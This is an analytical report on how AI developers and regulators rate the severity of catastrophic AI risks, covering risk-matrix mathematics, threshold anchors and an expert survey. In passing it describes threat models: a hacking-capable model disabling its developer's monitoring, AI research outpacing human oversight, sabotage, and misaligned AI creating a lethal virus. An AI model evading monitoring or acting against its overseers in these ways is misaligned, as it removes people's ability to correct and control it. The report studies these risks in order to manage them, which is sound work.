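OpenAI used this kind of evidence on 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It had also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and taken control of the computer running it. These results are strong grounds for saying that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but they don't show whether the likely result of misuse is a week of lost business or thousands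 of deaths.

Because of this, a higher tier in one field need not mean a worse outcome than a lower tier in another. For example, a model at Tier 3 for cyberattacks and Tier 2 for biology can break into protected systems by itself, but can only help novices make biological weapons that already exist. Smallpox, a known virus, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and a novice who recreated and released it could do far more harm than most cyberattacks. A manager who always dealt with the highest tier first would start with the cyberattacks. That might be right if they were much more likely, but the tiers alone could not justify the choice.

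Some of OpenAI's threshold descriptions do refer to severity. For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI gives the example of a new agent comparable to the most dangerous class on the list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which includes smallpox, plague and anthrax. It estimates that spreading the ability to make such an agent "could cause millions of deaths". The 2023 version of the framework had already distinguished a "weak" novel threat, at the "high" level, from a highly dangerous one at "critical". The biological levels therefore reflect a difference in expected harm, though a rough one. For the Critical threshold in self-improvement, OpenAI gives no death toll and describes only the danger that AI research will speed up until people can no longer oversee it. The 2025 framework calls for the same response at either threshold, which is to halt development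 until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

### Why the bar is high or low

OpenAI says it set its high bar in 2025 so that the most severe risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it left lesser harms to its other safety work. A high bar does help with this, because staff who must deal with every harmful use of a chatbot will have less time for pandemics. But the bar only separates the risks above it from those below. A risk of 5,000 deaths and a risk of five billion both clear it, and the definition gives no reason to give more attention to the second. Similarly, Anthropic says it left the legal figures out to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, instead of expanding it to cover every obligation.

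A high threshold for harm excludes some dangers. Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which described a critical model as one that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests and regarded it as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The 2025 version removed the category. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, limit the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that persuasion did not fit its "specific definition of severe harms". He finds this unconvincing, and argues that OpenAI still has its own responsibility even though society may well have to respond to persuasive AI too.

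He has a point, particularly about extreme cases. A model that could reliably persuade whole populations might help someone take power permanently without killing anyone, and a minimum number of deaths is a poor test for that. OpenAI argues that testing a model before release shows little about how people will use it to influence others. Harmful manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly for the EU's code, but it remains outside the company's other framework. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and has not set tiers for it.

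In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature expressed concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and called for care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. It did not need to set a very high threshold for catastrophic harm, because the law mainly requires openness. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A ban on every model that might contribute to more than 50 deaths would be much harder to defend.

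A definite number is also easier to enforce. Officials can count deaths and estimate damage after an incident, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether a "fundamental destabilization of global systems" had taken place. A low number is also useful because an AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people might reveal a method that could later kill millions. These are reasons to report such events to the authorities, but they don't help anyone decide which events to prevent first.

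### Whether the documents rank one risk above another

The clearest ranking by severity is OpenAI's comparison of biological and chemical threats. OpenAI intends to build safeguards against both, but gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, a position it repeats in the newer framework. The comparison is sound, since a disease, unlike a poison gas, can spread from person to person. However, it ranks only two hazards within a single category, so it does not help anyone compare a pandemic with a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes control.

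OpenAI's rules for choosing categories come close to a wider severity ranking. The company tracks a capability most closely if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". An existential catastrophe is irremediable by definition. But the harm needs only one of the two properties, so a sudden disaster that people could repair within a decade also qualifies. The criterion is pass or fail, and a capability gets no higher priority for meeting it more fully.

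The required safeguards also differ between categories, though for another reason. They depend on how harm could occur, and little on the number of possible victims. At the High level, OpenAI requires protection against malicious users for biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it also requires protection against the model itself before large-scale internal use, because a model skilled at hacking could switch off the company's own monitoring. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls at that level, because it regards High as an early milestone.

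Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry also become stricter from one threshold to the next. For known weapons, Anthropic wants developers to show that individuals and small teams could not misuse a model. For novel weapons the standard extends to well-funded groups, and for AI that automates research, to the most capable states. This ranks threats by how capable the attacker is, which partly matches how much damage they could do. AI that automates its own development could bring on all the other threats quickly, but a small group with a contagious virus could still kill more people than a state that stole a model to improve its industry.

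Legal reporting deadlines are the closest thing to a published ranking of urgency. Signatories of the EU's code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. The ten-day deadline is the same for one death or a million. California normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline depends on how soon the harm may come, and larger harms have no separate deadline.

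Developers may compare risks in more detail than these rules require. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers the scale of harm when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report that assesses each threat separately, gives an overall level of risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also has a threshold for sabotage by AI that would "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, so the threshold covers both permanence and probability.

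An overall assessment of this kind has to weigh a small chance of extinction against a larger chance of a pandemic. Assessors cannot do this using the capability tiers or a definition that both outcomes meet. They need separate estimates of probability and harm for each outcome, and readers of a published report need to see those estimates to judge whether the company has ranked its risks defensibly.

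## What the mathematics shows about an open-ended top band

A register that rates both a million deaths and human extinction at 5 cannot rank them by severity, and ranking them by likelihood alone often puts them in the wrong order. Cox showed in 2008 that part of this problem is common to every risk matrix. The rest arises because the top category has no upper limit, and simple arithmetic can measure it.

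### Why every risk matrix makes some ranking errors

According to Cox, a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often fewer than 10%. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post on his proofs, uses a four-cell grid to explain the problem. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a line at 0.5 splits each into "low" and "high". The matrix cannot rank two hazards in the same cell, and a guess would be right half the time.

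A hazard in a higher-rated cell can also have less expected harm than one in a lower-rated cell. For example, a hazard with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.55 belongs in the top cell and has an expected harm of 0.30, while one with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 belongs in a lower-rated cell but has an expected harm of 0.43. This happens because the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, while hazards with equal expected harm lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since the probability must fall as the severity rises. These curves cut across the cells wherever the designer draws the lines.

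*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) works through an example from Cox that uses an older version of the American military safety standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The hourly leak has "negligible" severity and the weekly one at least "marginal", so the weekly leak ranks higher. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly leak.

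Cox showed that a matrix can even do worse than random guessing when hazards' severity rises as their frequency falls. In one example, each hazard on the four-cell grid has a probability and severity that add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 on both axes is in the lowest-rated cell, with an expected harm of 0.14. One with a severity of 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 is in a higher-rated cell, but its expected harm is only 0.035. The matrix reverses the order of every pair of hazards that it rates differently in this example. Real registers rarely fit this pattern exactly, but most show it to some degree because big disasters tend to be rarer than small ones.

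Cox also proposed three rules that a designer can still satisfy. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A small increase in probability and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, as far as a grid allows. For a matrix with three bands on each axis and three colours, the only colouring that obeys all three rules is green for the left column and the bottom row, red for the top right cell and yellow for the rest. The bottom row contains the least likely risks, so they are green however severe they are.

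That colouring works when severity has an upper limit not far above the start of the top band, but it fails when the top band is open-ended. Suppose the lowest likelihood level covers everything below 0.2%, as in the UK's National Risk Register, and the top severity band covers everything from a million deaths upwards. The cell where they meet includes an extinction risk of just under 0.2%, or about 16 million expected deaths. The highest-priority cell in the grid, for a chance above 25%, starts at 250,000 expected deaths. If the designer colours the lowest-likelihood cell green, it will contain a risk 65 times larger than the smallest red risk. Red fails too, because the same cell includes a one-in-a-trillion chance of a million deaths. The cell therefore has to be yellow, which gives a manager almost no information. Anyone who considers extinction possible but very unlikely will put it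 in this cell.

### How far apart two risks in one cell can be

Range compression, Cox's term for giving very different risks the same rating, has a definite size in any cell with known limits. Let the top band start at *L* deaths and let the worst possible outcome be *M* deaths. Let the likelihood band run from a probability *p* up to *r* times *p*. The smallest expected harm in the cell is then p × L, and the largest is r × p × M. Dividing the second by the first gives

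(r × p × M) / (p × L) = r × M/L

The probability *p* cancels out, so the answer is the same for every likelihood band of the same width. The lowest band is an exception because it usually goes down to zero, which leaves the ratio without a limit.

For an ordinary cell with tenfold bands on both axes, the formula gives 10 × 10 = 100, the figure in the Ministry of Defence's guide. In the top severity band, *M* is the world's population, about 8.2 billion. With a tenfold likelihood band, two risks in the same cell can then differ by a factor of 82,000 if the top severity band starts at a million deaths, or about 20 billion if it starts at four, as on Sakhalin Energy's matrix.

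A gas leak could not kill 8.2 billion people, so *M* should be the worst outcome that the register's entries could produce. The UK register mainly scores harm within the country, so its *M* is about 70 million. Its top level starts at about 1,000 deaths and each of its likelihood bands spans a factor of five, which gives a total factor of 350,000.

The same thing happens with financial losses. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the oil-industry journal JPT of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. A $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, gets the same severity rating as a $20 million loss, although the two differ by a factor of 2,500 before likelihood is considered.

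A designer could raise *L*, but each tenfold increase reduces the factor only tenfold. Reducing it from 82,000 to the ordinary 100 would mean starting the top band at 820 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses for comparison a forecasting tournament that set its threshold for catastrophe close to that, at 800 million. However, with a threshold that high, a pandemic that killed 20 million people would fall below the top band, and the scale would need several more lower bands to separate it from an accident that killed 20.

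Moving the limits slightly can also reorder the risks, as Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found when they varied the width of the bands in a matrix. They know of no established method for choosing the limits. They also looked at 30 papers that recommended risk matrices to the oil industry, and none contained enough numbers to calculate how far the matrix distorted the risks.

### An invented register with three risks

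Suppose an AI developer keeps the register below. Its severity scale stops at 5, which covers a firm-ending loss, a million deaths and anything worse. Likelihood also has five levels: 1 for a chance below 0.2%, 2 for 0.2% to 1%, 3 for 1% to 5%, 4 for 5% to 25%, and 5 for anything higher. The score is likelihood multiplied by severity.

| Risk | Chance | Outcome | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected deaths |
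|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Firm-ending loss, no deaths | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 0.5% | 2 million deaths | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.2% | Human extinction | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16.4 million |

Risk A ranks first. B and C tie, although the expected deaths from C are 1,640 times higher. C's probability is only just high enough for level 2. If the assessors lowered it from 0.2% to 0.19%, C's score would drop to 5, which is half of B's and the same as that of a minor mishap that happens all the time.

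Suppose the developer finds a safeguard that cannot prevent C but would limit the toll to 10 million. The expected deaths from C would fall from 16.4 million to 20,000, but its score would still be 10. If the developer instead cut the chance of A from 2% to 0.9%, A's score would fall from 15 to 10, while the expected deaths from A would stay at zero. A manager whose performance the board judges by the register would therefore gain more by hiring lawyers to reduce the chance of A than by adopting the safeguard.

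It makes no difference if the company adds the ratings, as the shipping industry does. The scores become 8, 7 and 7, in the same order. Exact probabilities would make the ranking worse. Above the ceiling, the scale counts every harm *h* as if it were only *L*, so the best it can measure is

p × min(h, L)

where min means the smaller of the two. With *L* at a million deaths, this comes to 5,000 for B and 2,000 for C, so extinction would rank clearly below the pandemic instead of tying with it. Shavell's formula for a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes has the same shape, with the company's assets in place of *L*.

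Expected deaths don't capture all the harm in A, since the collapse of a company hurts many people without killing them, but financial losses can be roughly converted into deaths. The US Department of Transportation values each death that a safety measure prevents at $14.2 million in 2025, a figure that economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the expected loss from A is $20 billion, equivalent to about 1,400 deaths, or a seventh of B. The department did not design its figure for disasters that kill millions, but the company would have to be worth more than $7 trillion before A outweighed B.

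People may also feel that the second million deaths adds less than the first, and whether expected harm is the right measure is partly an ethical question, but the ranking of B and C does not depend much on the answer. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that a measure of risk must include how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, which the two axes of a matrix leave out. He describes a standard model in which the weight of a loss grows with its size raised to a power, which most studies put between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.5, an outcome has to be four times as large to count twice as much, and C is still about 26 times as important as B. The two could tie only if the weight of a loss almost stopped growing above a million deaths, and a scale with a ceiling assumes that it stops completely.

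Krisper gives a low-stakes example of an open-ended top band. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The severity scale has four levels, and the highest covers anything over 10 litres. The car scores 6 and the plane 4. Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, half the plane's 200, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year. The plane therefore leaks nearly eight times as much as the car, which makes the ranking more wrong than he thought.

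### Why the average harm depends on the rarest events

A severity rating of 5 gives only a minimum toll. To convert the rating into expected harm, an analyst needs the average toll of events in that band, which can depend mostly on extremely rare events.

The Pareto distribution, which statisticians often use for losses that vary over many orders of magnitude, makes this easy to see. In its simplest form, the chance that an event in the band kills more than *x* people is

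(L/x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly larger disasters become rarer. A toll above 10 million is a hundredth as likely as one above a million if α is 2, a tenth as likely if α is 1, and about a third as likely if α is 0.5. The curve has to stop at *M* because a disaster can't kill more people than there are. With *L* at a million deaths and *M* at 8.2 billion, the average toll is very close to 2 × *L* if α is 2, *L* × ln(*M*/*L*) if α is 1, and the square root of *L* × *M* if α is 0.5.

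| Exponent | Median toll | Average toll | Share of expected deaths from events that kill over a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 million | 2 million | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 million | 9 million | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 million | 91 million | 66% |

The median toll, which half of the events exceed, changes by less than a factor of three, while the average changes by a factor of 45. With an exponent of 0.5, only about one event in 50 kills more than a billion people, but those events account for two-thirds of the expected deaths. If the curve had no upper limit, the averages for exponents of 1 and 0.5 would be infinite. The average therefore depends partly on the worst possible outcome, which an open-ended band leaves out.

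Suppose two experts both give AI a 10% chance of causing a top-band disaster. One thinks the death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 2, and the other thinks the exponent is 0.5. The first expert's expected death toll is 200,000 and the second's is 9.1 million, but they would give the same answers on a form that asks only for the probability of each band. No AI disaster has killed a million people, so nobody can settle the disagreement by looking at past cases.

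A smooth curve may also be the wrong shape. On such a curve, extinction is the far end of a range, but some kinds of failure, such as the loss of control over a very capable AI system, might lead to extinction directly. If one top-band event in 1,000 killed everyone, it would add 8.2 million deaths to the average. With an exponent of 2, that would raise the average from 2 million to about 10 million. The average could therefore depend more on a judgement about one event in 1,000 than on everything the assessors know about the other 999.

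### What the anchors imply about dollars and deaths

Most severity scales have several anchors for each band, and an outcome qualifies if it meets any one of them. The Ministry of Defence accepts a single matrix for harm to people, the environment and property only if its users can express all three in common units, such as money. Dividing a band's money anchor by its death anchor gives the financial loss that the scale equates with one death.

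AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's law on advanced AI, gives a figure of about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. Other scales in this comparison range from $100,000 to $100 million.

| Scale | Deaths at the start of the top band | Money at the start of the top band | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
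| Sakhalin Energy | 4 | $100 million | $25 million |
| UK National Risk Register | About 1,000 | About £10 billion | £10 million |
| California, SB 53 | About 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 2,000, including grave injuries | About $200 billion | $100 million |
| 2026 expert survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The figures from the first four scales are reasonably close to the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death. OpenAI's figure is higher, though OpenAI states its minimums only roughly. The survey's figure is 142 times lower than the department's. At $14.2 million per death, a $100 billion loss is as bad as about 7,000 deaths, and a million deaths are as bad as a $14.2 trillion loss.

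The survey's top band therefore has a low threshold for money and a high one for deaths. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. On the survey's scale, an AI-related disaster of that size would be "severe" (level 4) by its deaths but "catastrophic" by its cost. The descriptions beside the money figure, from "economic collapse" to "global economic collapse", suggest a loss much larger than $100 billion, which the American economy produces in little more than a day.

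The mismatch appears only at the top of the scale. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per casualty. But level 4 spans four orders of magnitude in deaths, from 100 to a million, and only two in losses, from $100 million to $10 billion. The researchers originally started the top level at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after trials of the questionnaire because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Without that change, the implied price would have been $10,000 per death. The change also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion outside every level.

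A money anchor this low changes what a probability for the top band means. Suppose nine out of ten events that reach it are expensive accidents in which nobody dies, and the tenth kills 2 million people. The average toll is then 200,000 deaths, well below the death anchor of 1 million. Someone who reads "10% chance of a catastrophic outcome" as a 10% chance of a million deaths will overstate the expected deaths fivefold. But if the tenth event were extinction, the average would be 820 million deaths, and the same reader would understate the expected deaths by a factor of 820.

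The survey's researchers acknowledge that anchors in the same level may not be equivalent. For example, "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, is in the top level with a million deaths, but they suggest its severity might be closer to that of 100 million. If so, it would be 100 times as bad as the smallest qualifying death toll and, at the department's price per death, more than 10,000 times as bad as the smallest qualifying financial loss. They think a proper set of equivalents would need its own expert study. An organisation could start with less effort by using one price per death to set all its money anchors.

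### When the ceiling does no harm

None of this matters if the organisation would act the same way however its top-band risks were ranked. At the oil companies JPT describes, a red cell means "unacceptable, mitigation required", and most of the companies have a policy of reducing every red risk. A company that can afford every worthwhile measure against each of these risks does not need to know which is the largest.

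That is plausible for a factory with three or four serious hazards and well-known ways to control them, but much less so for AI. Besides limited money, a developer has a limited number of specialists and limited time before a release. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 24 kinds of risk, cites guidance from the US standards institute NIST that organisations must triage because their resources are finite. Work on a risk also has no obvious end point. A company might reasonably accept a 0.01% chance of its own bankruptcy, but a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to 820,000 expected deaths. The company therefore needs to know how much harm is at stake before it can decide what "full treatment" means for each risk.

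Ratings are of little use once risks compete for a budget because, as Wall points out, a manager then has to know how far each measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Suppose the developer in the example can afford only one of two measures. One would halve the chance of B, the disaster that kills 2 million people, and prevent 5,000 expected deaths. The other would reduce the chance of extinction by a hundredth of its present value and prevent 164,000. B would still score 10 in the register after the first measure, and the register would not show that the second prevents about 33 times as many expected deaths.

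Sometimes the same measures reduce every risk in the band, so the order matters less. This is more realistic for AI than for most industries, because a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists safeguards that could reduce many risks at once, including training a model to follow human intentions, protecting it from theft and filtering its inputs and outputs. A developer that needs all of these safeguards to prevent a million deaths would also need them to prevent extinction.

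But shared safeguards do not cover every risk. The same study argues that technical safeguards in a model cannot resolve the concentration of economic and political power, which comes from market structure and calls for competition policy, labour protections and other public measures. A content filter also will not protect a developer from a ruinous patent lawsuit. Even when a safeguard helps with every risk, the company must decide how strong to make it. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests may be good enough if the worst result is a costly fraud, but not if it is a new pandemic.

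Shared measures also expose a weakness in any priority list, however good its scores. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a list until the money runs out can conflict with choosing the best set of measures when their effects are uncertain and correlated. Suppose one filter blocks 90% of attempts to get help with a weapon. A second blocks 85% but relies on the same detection method, so everything the first misses also gets past the second. A third blocks only 60%, but its errors are independent of the first filter's. A company that can afford two filters and chooses by individual scores will buy the first and second, and 10% of attempts will succeed. With the first and third, only 4% would. A better severity scale would not have prevented this error, so the scale's ceiling does not explain every bad allocation.

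The most achievable way to make the ceiling harmless is to follow the Ministry of Defence's advice and use the rating only as a "coarse sift" to choose which risks to study. If an analyst then estimates the probability and toll of each top-band risk, and managers base their decisions on those estimates, the crudeness of the first rating does not matter. This works only if the organisation actually carries out the second step, but it does not require an unlimited budget or a safeguard that works against everything.

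There is little public evidence that AI developers compare risks numerically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's 2025 framework a score of 0% on a criterion that asks companies to state how much risk they will tolerate as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. The reviewers found no numerical probabilities for any of the specific risks. OpenAI may well have such estimates internally, but an outsider cannot check whether a "critical" rating led to a comparison between risks or was used instead of one.

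The initial screening can also exclude an extinction risk from further study, because many matrices combine severity with likelihood before anyone decides which risks to study. In the invented register, an extinction risk with a 0.19% chance scores 5 out of 25. An organisation that relies on further study should therefore order it for every risk with the highest severity rating, however unlikely the assessors think the risk is.

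## What a survey of 272 AI experts shows

In June 2026, Alexander Saeri and four colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland published one of the few surveys that compare many AI risks on a single severity scale, with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. But "catastrophic", the scale's top level, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion and also includes human extinction, so the same 10% estimate can refer to very different dangers.

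### How the experts answered

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. To qualify, experts needed two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Nearly half worked at universities, and nine worked for companies that build the most advanced models. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

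MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, has published the main question. Experts estimated how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over the next five years. They did this by dividing 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" gave a 10% chance of catastrophe. The researchers then averaged the points across experts.

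The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they thought a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would mean little even to specialists. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, which makes the two scenarios harder to compare.

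### Ten ways to reach the top level

The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm. These are six of the descriptions for level 5, "catastrophic":

| Kind of harm | Lower end of level 5 | Upper end of level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | More than 1 million deaths | Existential threat to humanity |
| Financial loss | $100 billion | More than $10 trillion |
| Infrastructure | Collapse across a continent | Global collapse |
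| Environment | Devastation across a continent | Global ecological collapse |
| Democracy | Global democratic collapse | Authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | Total surveillance state | Global loss of privacy |

The other four are property damage, toxic content, discrimination and violations of human rights. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, so a risk counted as a catastrophe if even one kind of harm reached that level.

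Some of these descriptions are much easier to meet than others. The example for infrastructure is several countries without power. In April 2025 a blackout cut power to most of Spain and Portugal for several hours, and an expert who relied on the example alone could count a similar event as catastrophic. The financial range also stops at a much lower level of harm than the physical one, since $10 trillion is less than a tenth of the world's annual economic output.

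The experts' comments, published anonymously, show how differently they used level 5. One pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall. Another, writing about misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with what people want), imagined an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and creates a virus that kills humanity. Points for either outcome go into level 5.

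In comments on four of the risks, experts treated $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. Those who commented on cyberattacks and fraud wrote that losses involving AI had already passed that threshold. If everyone had read the scale this way and agreed about the losses, the average chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100%. It was 21%, which means many experts must have read the scale differently or disagreed about the losses.

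Other comments concerned the scale's limits. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers had left this gap when they raised the financial threshold for level 5 tenfold. Another expert, writing about the loss of a shared view of reality, wanted "a higher category of impact than catastrophic" and mentioned the cost of the war in Ukraine and the deaths from COVID-19.

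The scale has no column for harm to AI systems, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. One expert thought it extremely unlikely that AI systems could suffer, but wrote that if they could, their suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all the suffering in factory farming. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings do not mean that experts consider it unimportant.

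### What the experts concluded

The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity, an average of the five levels. These five came out highest under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
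| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors and falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation is a separate risk. The 7% for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade news site, and the other figures come from the study.

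At least three risks outside the top five have a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. The chance for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%. The study puts governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, at about 14%. PPC Land gives 17% for environmental harm, but it misreports the experts' list of top concerns, so its figures need some caution.

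The mitigations reduced the chance of catastrophe for every risk, but all 24 stayed at 5% or higher. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The largest reductions were for risks that had started high. Experts may consider these risks easier to reduce, or the reductions may be larger only because high numbers have further to fall. The researchers say they cannot tell which from their data.

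These percentages do not give the chance that AI will cause at least one catastrophe. If each of 18 risks independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the experts had the same few events in mind for every risk, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns readers not to combine the percentages.

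An average can also hide strong disagreement. If nine experts give a risk a 1% chance of catastrophe and the tenth gives it 91%, the average is 10%. The researchers say that experts differed sharply over how many points to put on level 5, especially for risks without precedent, such as misalignment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive chart of the results, wrongly describes the figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". Each expert divided points among the levels instead of choosing one. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average share of points put on level 5, which could come from many moderate estimates or a few very high ones.

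### A near tie that depends on an unknown

Dangerous capabilities and false information are 0.05 apart in mean severity, but nearly 9 percentage points apart in their chance of catastrophe. The means are close because the experts expected false information to do slightly more harm when it doesn't cause a catastrophe. Without the points on level 5, the mean would be (3.49 − 5 × 0.215) / 0.785 = 3.08 for dangerous capabilities and, by the same calculation, 3.21 for false information.

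If the average catastrophe has size *A* for dangerous capabilities and *B* for false information, the expected harm from catastrophes is the same for both when

0.215 × A = 0.128 × B

B / A = 1.68

False information would therefore have the same expected harm as dangerous capabilities if its average catastrophe were about 1.7 times as large, and more if the ratio were higher. The researchers did not ask how large the average catastrophe would be, so their results cannot show which risk has the greater expected harm.

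A factor of 1.7 is much smaller than the factor of 45 by which the average toll varied in the earlier calculations for a top band that starts at a million deaths. If a typical catastrophe from either risk killed 2 million people, but one in 100 catastrophes from dangerous capabilities killed everyone, dangerous capabilities would account for about 18 million expected deaths, 70 times the 256,000 from false information.

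A difference in that direction is plausible, because a new weapon or an AI system that copies itself seems a more direct route to extinction than a false news story. But the gap could be smaller or reversed, because many catastrophes from dangerous capabilities might be expensive cyberattacks that kill nobody, while false information could contribute to a war. One expert argued that people who cannot agree on basic facts lose the institutions that protect them from species-level disasters.

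Even the factor of 1.7 is uncertain. Different, partly overlapping groups of experts rated the two risks, and the intervals for the risks' chances of catastrophe overlap slightly. Using the most extreme values in both intervals, the factor could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.0. A larger survey could narrow that range, but it would provide no information about the size of the catastrophes unless it included a question about size.

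### Why averaging the levels adds a second distortion

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, which presents the study's data, defines "expected severity" as the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. In its example, levels 1 to 5 have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which gives an expected severity of 2.55.

This treats the levels as evenly spaced, so that going from "severe" to "catastrophic" adds as much harm as going from "negligible" to "minor". The financial anchors show how far that is from the truth. The table below gives each level a typical loss near the middle of its range, counted in powers of ten:

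| Level | Chance | Part of the mean | Typical loss | Part of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | 20% | 0.20 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 2, minor | 30% | 0.60 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| 3, substantial | 30% | 0.90 | $10 million | $3 million |
| 4, severe | 15% | 0.60 | $1 billion | $150 million |
| 5, catastrophic | 5% | 0.25 | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Total | 100% | 2.55 | | About $50.2 billion |

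Level 5 makes up a tenth of the mean but 99.7% of the expected loss. The share of expected loss depends little on the figure assumed for a typical catastrophe. Even at $100 billion, the lowest loss that qualifies, it would be 97%.

Two changes in the experts' answers can therefore raise the mean by the same amount but raise expected harm by very different amounts. Moving one point in 100 from "negligible" to "minor" would raise the mean by 0.01 and the expected loss by about $1,000. Moving it from "severe" to "catastrophic" would also raise the mean by 0.01, but would raise the expected loss by about $10 billion.

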